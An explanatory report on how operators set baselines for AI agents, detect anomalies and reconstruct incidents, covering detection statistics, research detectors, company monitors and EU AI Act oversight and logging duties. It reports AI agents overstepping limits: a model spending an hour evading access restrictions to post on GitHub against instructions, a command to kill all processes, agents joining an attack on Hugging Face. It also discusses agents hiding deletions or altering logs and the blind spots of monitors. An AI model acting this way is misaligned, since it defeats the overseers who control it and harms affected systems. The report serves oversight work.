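The longest turns lasted at least 60 times as long as the median turn. A service with this distribution and a million turns a day would have about 1,000 turns longer than 45 minutes every day, so length alone is a poor reason to suspect an agent. The median barely moved while the longest turns nearly doubled, so tracking only the median would have missed the change.

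Interruptions are equally hard to interpret, because they don't always mean that the agent has misbehaved. Experienced users interrupt more often than beginners. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they need to. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

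The agent also stops on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, so an increase in questions may mean that the work has become harder. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be asking at the right moments.

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 individual tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls overall, 87% of those on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. These three figures are upper bounds, because the Claude model that classified the calls sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none. Only 0.8% of the calls seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

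Operators at other organisations should be careful about using these numbers as a baseline. They come from one company's models, and the detailed ones come from a product that people use overwhelmingly for software. The sample of tool calls also mixes real work with tests. One of its riskiest groups was calls that built hidden routes for stealing access keys, and Anthropic believes many such calls were security evaluations. A baseline that included the tests would count simulated attacks as normal behaviour.

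### Which past runs are comparable?

Every history or peer baseline requires a decision about which past cases to include. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem. One case belongs to many classes at once, and the frequency of an event, such as one of the finance company's agents opening a payroll file, can differ between them.

| Past runs considered | Number of runs | Runs that opened a payroll file |
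|---|---|---|
| All the company's agents | 10,000 | 40 (0.4%) |
| Finance agents | 500 | 35 (7%) |
| Finance agents checking travel expenses | 20 | 0 |
| Finance agents checking travel expenses with the current model | 3 | 0 |

Opening the payroll file is rare across the company and fairly common in finance, but it has not happened in the runs most like the present one. The narrow classes are more like the new run, but they contain too few cases to show much. None of the 20 runs in one class opened the file, and neither did any of the three in another. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% in the first class and 63% in the second.

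Whatever formula is used, choosing the class requires some idea of what influences the behaviour. If the agent's assignment determines which files it opens, the company should compare runs with similar assignments and ignore the department. If the model's version matters more, the company should separate the versions, even though that leaves very little data.

This is why a new model version can make much of a record useless. GPT-5.2's rate of false claims about tools, for example, would have been a bad baseline for GPT-5.4. But a new version doesn't change everything. The longest Claude Code turns grew smoothly across model releases, whereas Anthropic would have expected jumps if the models' abilities alone had set their length. An operator can keep the parts of the record that depend on the surrounding program, such as which servers it contacts, and start again with the parts that depend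 on the model's choices. Replaying old tasks with the new model, as in deployment simulation, can supply a provisional baseline for those choices.

A new tool causes a subtler problem. If an agent had no delete command last month, its record contains no deletions, but that is no evidence about whether it will use the command carefully. The same problem arises when an agent that only retrieves information later gains the authority to start more consequential processes, a change that TechRadar's article describes.

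People can give a system new tasks without anyone deciding to change the system itself. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. By April, the mix of work was noticeably different from what a baseline from October would have described.

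### Fixed and self-updating baselines

An operator can keep a baseline up to date by recalculating it from recent behaviour, but the baseline may then include behaviour the operator does not want.

Suppose an agent opens 20 files a day, and its operator wants an alert whenever the number is more than 50% above the baseline. The number then rises by 1% a day, either because the company is growing or because the agent has started to read files it doesn't need.

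With a baseline fixed at 20, the alert comes when

*20 × 1.01<sup>d</sup> > 30*

which first happens on day 41. It then repeats every day. If the growth is legitimate, the operator will soon learn to ignore it.

With a baseline equal to the average of the previous 30 days, the alert never comes. Under steady growth of 1% a day, that average is always about 86% of today's figure:

*today / average of the previous 30 days ≈ 1 / 0.86 ≈ 1.16*

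The agent is therefore never more than about 16% above its baseline, even though after a year it opens about 756 files a day, nearly 38 times as many as at the start. A sudden jump from 20 files to 40 would trigger the alert at once, so a self-updating baseline catches abrupt changes much better than slow ones.

A longer averaging period catches slower drift but takes longer to adjust to legitimate change. Operators can reduce the problem by keeping two baselines, with a moving one to detect sudden changes and a fixed one to measure how far the system has moved in total. When the two diverge, somebody can investigate and decide whether to reset the fixed one. This takes work and requires someone who can tell growth in the business from growth in unnecessary access. Some limits, such as a ban on sending salary data outside the company, should stay the same regardless of the agent's recent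 behaviour.

### When common behaviour is wrong

A monitor that raises alerts only for rare behaviour relies on common behaviour being acceptable. A reasonable argument for this is that people see common behaviour often, and when they object to it they can change the agent's instructions, remove its permissions or stop using it. They have had many chances to correct anything that still happens regularly, so most of it is probably fine. The operator also has limited time, and an alert in every run would be useless.

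The argument fails if nobody checks what the agents do. In the Salt Labs survey, more than six in ten respondents thought they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what a particular agent had done the previous day. Behaviour can then become routine without anyone having approved it. About half of the respondents had confirmed or suspected that an agent took an unintended or unauthorised action in the past year. A company that builds its baseline from a month of recorded activity may include some actions of this kind and later treat them as normal.

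People can also see a problem repeatedly and come to accept it because nothing terrible has happened yet. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, engineers had found on several flights that hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets. The repeated damage was evidence of a design fault, but managers took each safe return as further evidence that the fault was tolerable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

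Comparing an agent with its peers doesn't reveal a fault they all share, and agents that run on the same model are likely to share faults. Different models can also have faults in common. Overconfidence is one such fault, so a peer baseline would flag as abnormal an agent that judged its own chances of success accurately.

A baseline taken from a group also misleads when most of the group misbehaves. Suppose ten agents are working on a test that should need no outside connections. Six make 40 connections each and four make none. The median is 40, so a monitor that flags departures from the median will pick out the four agents that behaved properly. In the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, more than half of the group took part, so a comparison within that group would have made joining the attack look normal.

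Rare behaviour is often harmless. Irreversible actions made up less than 1% of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled, but an irreversible action such as sending an email to a customer may be exactly what the operator wanted. Frequency can show that behaviour has changed or that one agent differs from the rest. The operator needs a standard independent of the agents' own conduct to decide whether the behaviour is acceptable, such as the specification, the task or the judgement of a competent person.

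### What security teams report

In November 2026 the security company Abnormal AI published a survey of 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. The company reports that 46% said they were "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining it, a figure that may come from a different question. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reported that the lack of baselines was making agents harder to secure.

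About two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at the same job. Only about one in seven fell between the two groups, which is strange for a skill that organisations presumably acquire by degrees. One possible reason is that respondents had different kinds of agent in mind. Describing normal behaviour is fairly easy for a team whose agents run a few fixed routines, but not for one whose agents take on any task an employee gives them.

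Other answers are also hard to reconcile. According to IT Brew, 87% said their organisation had mostly or fully put behavioural baselines into operation. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software identities than from people. Yet 76.2% kept baselines for people's sign-ins, and only about half kept them for agents, service accounts or connections between applications. Respondents were apparently more confident about monitoring software identities than their baselines justified.

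The survey measures what security staff believe, and nobody tested whether their baselines worked. Abnormal AI also stands to benefit from the finding that 43% expected agents to receive their largest investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years. Its *AI Security* advertises a product that builds behavioural baselines for every user, application and agent. Still, Patricia Titus, one of the company's security executives, gave IT Brew practical advice that doesn't depend on buying anything. She said organisations should first find out which agents they have and make somebody responsible for each one, including for describing its normal behaviour.

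### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will require the ability to notice anomalies in "high-risk" systems. These include some systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. An agent that screens job applicants could fall under these rules, but one that fixes ordinary software bugs probably would not.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand a system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Providers must help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much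 on a machine. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances.

Article 14 doesn't define an anomaly or state which baseline overseers should use. In the payroll example, a provider could argue that there was nothing to detect because the agent had permission, and an employee whose salary it read could argue the opposite. The article also doesn't set a time limit or a share of anomalies that overseers must catch. The wording of the 2021 proposal was more demanding. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) records that it required overseers to "fully understand" the system and to be able to address signs of anomalies "as soon as possible", but the adopted article contains neither phrase.

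Article 26 of the law requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. This makes the provider's specification an important reference for monitoring, although a provider writing general instructions can't know every task that a deployer will assign. Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A deployer who keeps them only that long could lose evidence of slow drift, such as the change in Claude Code's work, which took place over seven months.

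Regulators will also have to decide how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a system's dashboard has warnings, which appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight* gives as an example of a monitoring measure. An experiment could insert known anomalies into the system's work and count how many the overseers notice. A company could pass the checklist even if its overseers missed most of the anomalies.

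Technical standards might settle some of these questions. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, but they missed the August 2025 deadline. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal with which systems count as high-risk, which is a different question from what counts as an anomaly in one.

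A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I.

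## Detecting departures from normal

Once an operator has chosen a baseline, software can compare new behaviour with it. The data the software must examine depends on the kind of anomaly. A point anomaly is a single action that is unusual on its own, such as an invoice-filing agent sending 40 gigabytes of data outside the company. A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its circumstances, such as an agent refunding $900 to a customer who bought a $12 cable, when the same refund for a returned $900 laptop would be normal. A collective anomaly is a set of actions that are unusual only in combination, such as an agent looking up 5,000 customers' addresses one at a time in an afternoon.

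A simple limit on file size would catch the 40 gigabytes. The monitor can catch the refund only if it also has the customer's order. *Facade* describes a similar system, which Google has used against insider threats since 2018. It judges each action, such as opening a document, together with facts about the user and anyone else involved. The monitor can catch the address lookups only by counting them over the whole session.

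### From behaviour to an alert

A detector turns behaviour into numbers, combines them into an anomaly score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. One simple score counts how many standard deviations a value lies from its usual average:

*score = (today's value − usual average) / usual standard deviation*

Suppose an agent opens an average of 20 files a day, with a standard deviation of 4, and the daily numbers follow a bell curve. A threshold of 3 standard deviations above the average triggers an alert on any day with more than 32 files, which happens by chance about once in two years. A threshold of 2 standard deviations catches smaller changes but gives a false alarm about every six weeks.

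Operators can make a detector too strict or too loose about what it flags. *ProvAgent* (2026) compares several systems that detect intruders on computer networks. One was so strict that in some tests it found no real attacks, while others found some attacks but raised so many false alarms that the real ones were hard to pick out.

A threshold on single days is slow to find small, lasting changes. If the agent's average rises from 20 files to 22, a day with more than 32 files is still rare, and the alert takes 161 days on average. A cumulative-sum test finds the change sooner by adding up small excesses:

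*S<sub>today</sub> = max(0, S<sub>yesterday</sub> + today's files − 21)*

The 21 is halfway between the usual average of 20 and the raised average of 22 that the operator wants to catch. If the agent opens 24, 19 and 25 files on three successive days, the sum goes from 0 to 3, then 1, then 5. The sum keeps falling back towards zero while the average stays at 20, but grows by about one a day once the average reaches 22. An alert set at a sum of 32 gives false alarms as rarely as the single-day rule does, but it detects the rise after about 29 days instead of 161.

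The cumulative sum test also sooner detects the change in the agent whose file count grew by 1% a day from 20. Ignoring random variation, the sum passes its threshold of 32 on day 22, whereas an alert set at 50% above a fixed baseline took until day 41.

The test still needs a stable baseline, because a 30-day moving average would usually absorb a rise from 20 to 22 before the sum reached 32.

### Ten harmful sessions in a million

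Suppose a company's agents run 1 million sessions a day, of which ten are harmful. The company's detector catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 998,990 | about 998,991 |
| All | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The detector is right about 99.9% of all sessions, but an alert has less than a 1% chance of being true:

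*P(harmful | alert) = 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%*

If each alert takes five minutes to check, the company needs about 84 hours of work a day, or more than ten full-time reviewers, to find nine harmful sessions.

Catching more of the harmful sessions barely changes this, since catching all ten would add only one true alert a day. The false-alarm rate matters far more. It would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.0009% for half of the alerts to be true. The company could instead apply the detector only where harm is more likely. If all ten harmful sessions are among 10,000 that can move money, checking only those gives nine true alerts and about ten false ones. But if the company is wrong about where harm will occur, it will miss harmful sessions among those it doesn't check.

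### What false alarms do to attention

A reviewer who has checked 100 false alerts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false too, and may stop checking properly. People in medicine and aviation call this alarm fatigue. Organisations may also restrict the alarm or turn it off. In August 1997 Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill on its approach to Guam, and 228 people died. A ground system there could warn controllers about aircraft flying too low, but the US Federal Aviation Administration had restricted it because it gave so many nuisance warnings. The accident investigators listed the restriction among the contributing factors.

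Companies that monitor agents have begun to publish figures on their alerts. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that covers more than 10,000 agent sessions a day at Uber. A language model screens each session, and a second model, which has access to source code, company policies and a list of known attacks, investigates anything suspicious. Analysts who reviewed the alerts judged that 34% were real problems, 17% were real but not malicious, mostly from Uber's own security testers, and 49% were false.

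Those proportions are good compared with the 0.9% above, but there were soon more alerts about exposed passwords and keys than people could review. By the time an alert appeared, the password or key had often already left the company.

The same system raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks in the team's benchmark. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.2%, which would produce more than 100 false alerts a day at Uber's volume. Li and colleagues add that many alerts labelled false in real use came from complicated but harmless sessions, such as work on large codebases. Attacks also made up 14% of the benchmark, a far higher share than in normal use.

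*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, an unsigned summary of a 2026 conference talk by two Salesforce security staff, reports that the company's detector reduces about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts. That is a manageable number, but any detector can produce 30 alerts a day if its owner raises the threshold far enough. The important figure is the number of harmful sessions it missed, which nobody knows. The summary also advises security teams to expect extra noise during about the first 14 days of a new agent's use, and to warn analysts so that they don't lose trust in the detector early on.

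False alarms do more harm when they interrupt the person doing the work. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tests ways of finding unapproved agents on company computers, points out that a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a security analyst's time. But if the response is a notice that an employee has to acknowledge, a detector that goes off every time a programmer builds a program will lose employees' trust within a day.

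### Learning a workflow from past runs

Two research systems for agents, TraceAegis and TrajAD, describe normal runs differently. Liu, Ruan and colleagues built TraceAegis for agents with a regular workflow (*TraceAegis*, 2025). It learns only from normal runs, and it needs only a log of the tool calls in order, with their inputs and outputs, not the agent's reasoning trace.

One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. For someone with ankle pain and anxiety, it fetches a list of symptom keywords, asks for recommended departments, and then gets checklists from orthopaedics and psychiatry. TraceAegis builds its description of normal behaviour like this:

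1. It sorts the tools into levels according to the order of past calls. The keyword tool is at the top, the recommendation tool is below it, and the departments share the lowest level because the agent may contact them in any order.
2. It splits each run into short units that follow those levels, such as keywords, then recommendation, then orthopaedics.
3. A language model writes a rule for each unit and merges the rules from similar runs. If knee pain and arm pain have both led to orthopaedics, the merged rule accepts either.
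4. For a new run, the system first checks whether each unit has occurred before. If it has, a language model checks whether its conditions fit the rule.

The order check would flag an agent that contacted a department before asking for a recommendation. The rule check would flag one that followed the usual order but sent a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

The researchers tested the system on this agent and on one that handles purchase requests. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs followed an unfamiliar sequence, which the researchers produced by giving the agent improper tasks or planting malicious instructions in a tool's output. The other half followed a familiar sequence but contained a wrong connection, such as back pain leading to psychiatry.

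The TraceAegis paper reports F1, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of anomalies caught) and is 1 for a perfect detector. With its two best language models, TraceAegis scored 0.95 and 0.97 on the hospital agent and 0.94 and 0.93 on the purchasing agent. The same models without the learned rules scored between 0.65 and 0.87. In purchasing, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences and 130 of the 150 familiar ones. With the weakest model, it caught only 64 of the 150 familiar sequences, so the rule check depends heavily on the model that carries it out.

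These are strong results, but the published figures imply that even the two best models wrongly flagged 3% to 8% of normal runs. At a million sessions a day, that would mean tens of thousands of false alerts daily.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

An operator who knows which step went wrong can return the agent to the point just before it, without restarting the task. The TraceAegis team reports no score for locating the faulty step, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made locating it a main goal of *TrajAD*.

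TrajAD represents a run as the instruction followed by a series of steps, each with the agent's reasoning, its action and the result. It has no separate profile of normal behaviour. The researchers trained a small language model with 4 billion parameters on labelled examples to detect anomalous runs and identify the first step that went wrong in each.

They made the anomalous examples from successful runs in an existing collection covering mathematics, reasoning, coding, web browsing and simulated physical tasks. For each run, they picked a step and introduced one of three faults:

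- an error that makes the task fail, such as a wrong input to a tool
- wasted work, such as cleaning the same object twice
- carrying on when the task is already finished or has become impossible

Another language model then wrote the rest of the run as if the fault had happened. The researchers had chosen the faulty step themselves, so no one had to label it. This method produced 31,742 anomalous runs, each paired with its original. People who checked 500 samples agreed with the recorded step in 94.5% of cases.

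| | F1 for detecting an anomaly | Right step found and described |
|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| TrajAD, familiar kinds of task | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| TrajAD, simulated physical tasks left out of training | 83.1% | 38.3% |

(TrajAD's F1 averages the scores for normal and anomalous runs, so it is not directly comparable with TraceAegis's.)

To count as correct in the right-hand column, an answer must give the exact step and a roughly matching description of the fault. The researchers added the description because models could reach about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often by guessing. Models' ability to detect faults carried over to a new kind of task much better than their ability to locate them. Even on familiar tasks, an operator who relied on TrajAD to rewind an agent would get a correct diagnosis only about half the time. Rewinding to a step after the fault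 would leave the fault in place.

### What planted faults leave out

Planted faults give researchers thousands of examples with known answers, which real incidents can't supply. But they test only the faults that somebody thought of. TrajAD was trained on the same three types of fault it was tested on, and each anomalous run had one fault with a definite starting point. A real run can go wrong gradually, for instance when an agent makes a reasonable guess and then spends 50 steps building on it as if it were fact. There may be no correct answer as to which step was the first error.

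The tests' examples of normal behaviour may be equally unrealistic. TrajAD's normal runs were successful demonstrations, filtered for sound reasoning, and TraceAegis's came from agents with nearly fixed workflows. Real work includes harmless detours, vague instructions and tasks nobody has assigned before, and these are likely to cause most false alarms. A model-written ending might differ in style from the original run, and a detector could learn to recognise the style instead of the fault.

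Both test sets also contained about as many anomalous runs as normal ones, though for TraceAegis this ratio is inferred from its published scores. Precision measured at that ratio is of little use for predicting performance when one run in 100,000 is harmful.

The TraceAegis team ran a more realistic test, in which a technology company's staff attacked an agent that looks for security flaws in code. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 runs in which the sequence of steps was disturbed, such as one where the agent wrote its report before checking its findings. However, the team had designed these attacks, and the agent worked in five regular stages.

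### A statistical pass, then a reader

Having a language model read every session is expensive, so companies have started to filter sessions with a cheaper method first. Google offers one such service, which was available to selected customers in September 2026. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Statistical models scan all the traffic, a language model reads the sessions they flag, and a closer analysis of individual tool calls follows where necessary.

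Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes an example in which a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, each time from a different starting point, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule, but the statistical layer flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive. The language model then reads the exchange, concludes that somebody is systematically copying the catalogue, and reports "resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a 95% probability. It also recommends limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool.

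This is a collective anomaly, and a filter that examined each call separately would probably have missed it. Whether the verdict is right depends on facts outside the session, since a manager doing the annual stocktake could make the same request. Google Cloud's overview gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is unclear whether findings rated at 95% are correct 95% of the time.

The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down. It also can't stop the action it is analysing, although a customer can set up an agent to halt later steps after a serious finding.

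A second layer can remove most of the false alerts in the million-session example. Suppose a language model reads the 1,009 flagged sessions, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. About eight true alerts and ten false ones remain. But both layers must flag a harmful session before it reaches a person, so the share caught falls from 90% to 81%. Li and colleagues measured this trade-off in Uber's system. With the screening layer, the system caught 67% of the attacks in their benchmark and raised no false alarms. Without it, the system caught about 80%, raised two false alarms and cost 29% more per task.

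The arithmetic also assumes that the language model's errors are independent of the filter's and of those of any other model that checks its work. In *Taxi* (2026), four agents built on models from three companies each judged the same 2,737 warnings from a program that scans code for security flaws. Of these warnings, 89% were false alarms. All four agents misjudged the same 574 warnings, compared with about 120 if their errors had been independent. Adding a second and third reviewer therefore helps less than multiplying their error rates suggests, at least when all the reviewers are language models.

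### Watching the whole sequence

OpenAI began monitoring whole runs after checks on single actions had failed. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public website for code. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour getting round the restrictions on its outside access and then submitted its results on GitHub.

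OpenAI paused the model's use and built a monitor that reviews the run as it develops, looking for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the agent continue. A false alarm therefore interrupts the user's work. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

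OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill, which timed out before it ran. The low rating seems to reflect that lucky timeout rather than the harm the command could have done. OpenAI published no numbers, and a test made up of known problem cases can't show how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work.

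An earlier OpenAI monitor, which covers the company's own coding agents, seems to produce a manageable number of alerts. IT Brief Australia reports that in five months and tens of millions of runs, the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest severity. Deliberate tests caused many of the moderate alerts. The monitor also flagged every case that employees reported separately, which is encouraging, but this comparison can't reveal harm that both the employees and the monitor missed.

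### Warning before a limit is crossed

For a physical system, a monitor can often predict the next few seconds and give a warning before anything goes wrong. Suppose a delivery drone must stay at least 10 metres from buildings. Its software repeatedly predicts how close the drone will come during the next five seconds. If the predictions were perfect, the monitor could warn whenever the predicted distance fell below 10 metres. Since they aren't, the monitor needs a safety margin, and conformal prediction is a way to choose one from past errors:

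1. Collect 99 past flights that played no part in building the predictor.
2. For each flight, record the largest amount by which the software overestimated the distance.
3. Sort these 99 errors and take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 3 metres.
4. On new flights, warn whenever the predicted distance is below 13 metres.

The software is guaranteed, with at least 95% probability, not to overestimate the distance by more than 3 metres at any point in a new flight. On flights where the error stays within that limit, the drone can't come within 10 metres of a building without a warning.

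The reasoning is short. If the new flight is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 95 is therefore 95%. In general, for *n* past flights and an accepted failure rate *α*, the margin is the error in position

*k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up*

The guarantee holds even if the predictor is bad or its errors don't follow a bell curve. A bad predictor gets a wide margin, so the monitor gives more false warnings. A stricter guarantee requires more data, which is the same problem that rare failures pose. For 99.9%, the formula requires at least 999 flights.

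The argument requires the old and new flights to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their probabilities. Distribution shift, a change in the situations the system meets, breaks this assumption. If the 99 flights were in summer, the 3-metre margin may be too small for winter winds. New software can also break the assumption, as can a pilot who flies differently because of the warnings. Treating 99 moments from one flight as 99 separate flights would also invalidate the calculation.

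Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all flights. If a fifth of them are in strong wind, the margin could hold on 99% of calm flights and only 79% of windy ones and still meet the guarantee. An operator would therefore be wrong to rely on the 95% when flying in strong wind.

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) applies conformal prediction to requirements written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, such as staying above a certain height for the next minute. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extends this to systems that behave differently in use than in the simulator where engineers designed them. It keeps a guarantee if the engineers know an upper limit on how far conditions in use differ from those in the simulator. This is an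 improvement for a drone whose simulator models the wind slightly inaccurately, but in the most worrying situations nobody knows how large the change will be, so nobody can supply the limit.

### Anomalous is not the same as harmful

The drone's monitor warns about something its operator has already decided is bad. Most detectors for agents have no such limit to work with, so they use unusualness as a substitute for harm. As a result, they can flag unusual behaviour that is harmless and miss harmful behaviour that is common.

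Plenty of unusual behaviour is harmless, for example when an agent gets a new kind of assignment. About a sixth of Uber's alerts were real but not malicious, and most of those came from people whose job was to imitate attackers. There is still good reason to look at unusual behaviour, because nobody can list every way an agent might cause harm, and organisations have few past incidents to learn from. *Facade* is built around this shortage of incidents. An anomaly detector might catch a kind of harm that nobody has described yet, which a list of known harms cannot do.

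Harmful behaviour can look the same as ordinary behaviour in the records that a detector uses. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports on a detector for agents that leak stored information after somebody has tampered with their memory. A leaking agent recalls something from its memory and emails it, as does a harmless agent that reminds its team of a deadline. The two runs differed only in the recipient's address, which the detector's data left out. In a test with 4,360 harmless sessions, the detector flagged agents just for recalling something before sending an email. A different threshold would not have helped, because the two kinds of run had the same score.

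Even a complete record of normal behaviour sometimes cannot show whether an activity is allowed. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes an agent and an ordinary program that ran the same script with the same pattern of connections and differed only in which outside service they contacted. Whether an employee may use that service depends on company policy.

When people can define a harm in advance, it is better to check for it directly. After its reviewers fell behind, Uber added a check that searches prompts for text that looks like a password or key and blocks those prompts before they leave the company. Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, it flagged 212 suspected credentials, of which 206 were real. The check needs no baseline, and it works just as well if every agent in the company is making the same mistake.

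## Reconstructing what a system has done

An operator who receives an alert has to infer from records what the system did beforehand. Those records may be incomplete, wrong or too long to read.

Reconstructing an incident means establishing which actions occurred, in what order, which system performed them, and why. Suppose the only good copy of some data disappears from a company's storage, and several agents had access to it. The storage system's log may be enough to show that the data was deleted. The company can tell whether this happened before or after last night's backup failed only if the clocks on the storage and backup systems agree. If all the agents log in through one shared account, the log can't show which one deleted the data. The reason is usually the hardest to establish, because the company can read the agent's instructions and reasoning trace but can't assume that the trace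 reflects what drove the behaviour.

### Flight recorders, car recorders and transcripts

Accident investigators can reconstruct events from recorders built for the purpose. An airliner carries a cockpit voice recorder and a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as height, control positions and autopilot modes. US rules require modern airliners to record at least 88 kinds of measurement and keep the last 25 hours. Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a crash. A 2024 US rule extends the recorded period before the crash from 5 seconds to 20. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can stay in their lane without the driver's help. It requires a further recorder, which logs when the automated system switches on or off and when it signals the driver to take over.

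| Question | Airliner | Car | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions occurred? | Control positions, engine settings, modes | Speed, braking, accelerator | Tool calls and their results |
| In what order? | Regular readings on a common clock | Several readings a second, for a few seconds | Step order within one run, but comparing runs requires timestamps |
| Who or what performed them? | Autopilot status and the pilots' voices | Record of whether the automated system was on | The run's identifier, unless agents share an account |
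| For what reason? | Cockpit conversation and the autopilot's design | Little direct evidence | Instructions and, where kept, the reasoning trace |

A transcript contains more about the reasons for actions than the other recorders do, but it can be less secure. Pilots can't edit a flight recorder's data, but an agent with enough access to the computer it runs on may be able to alter its own logs.

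Purpose-built recorders lose data too. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, nobody stopped the voice recorder, which kept only two hours of sound and so recorded over the event. Both recorders on Jeju Air flight 2216 stopped about four minutes before the aircraft crashed in South Korea in December 2024, killing 179 people.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act sets a logging duty for high-risk AI systems, which will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Such a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

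- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on the market
- the deployer's monitoring of its operation

Article 12 lists specific contents only for systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to identify people at a distance. Those systems must log at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of an agent that screens job applicants would have to work out whether "relevant" events include every tool call, and whether to keep the reasoning trace. The article doesn't mention protecting logs from the system itself. The Act exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market, so the logging duty would probably not cover an incident during a developer's own tests.

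### When a search finds nothing

Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that a certain agent deleted the data, and the company's records capture 90% of deletions. They search the records and find nothing. Out of 1,000 agents in this position, 200 would have deleted the data, and 20 of those would have left no record. The other 800 would have no record because they deleted nothing. The probability that this agent did it is therefore

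*20 / (20 + 800) ≈ 2.4%*

In general, let *p* be the probability before the search and *m* the chance that an agent that took the action would leave no record. If the records contain no false entries, Bayes' rule gives

*P(action | no record) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)*

The result depends heavily on *m*. If deleting the data leaves no record half the time, 100 of the 200 would go unrecorded, and the probability falls only to 100 / 900, or about 11%.

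The 90% figure is an average over all deletions and may not hold for the one under investigation. An agent that deletes data by mistake may leave the log intact, but one that is avoiding detection may also delete the log entry. Investigators who apply the average to an agent that hides its deletions will be too confident that nothing was deleted.

| Assumption | Finding | Probability that the agent deleted the data |
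|---|---|---|
| Records capture 90% of deletions | No record | 2.4% |
| Records capture 90%, but the search finds only 80% of what they contain | No record | 6.5% |
| An agent that deletes data leaves no record half the time | No record | 11.1% |
| Two independent logs each capture 90% | No record in either | 0.25% |
| Records capture 90%, and 1% of innocent agents have a false entry | A record | 95.7% |

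A second log helps a great deal, but only if the two fail independently. If the agent can alter both, most of the benefit is lost, so a log kept by another organisation is especially useful.

### The attack on Hugging Face

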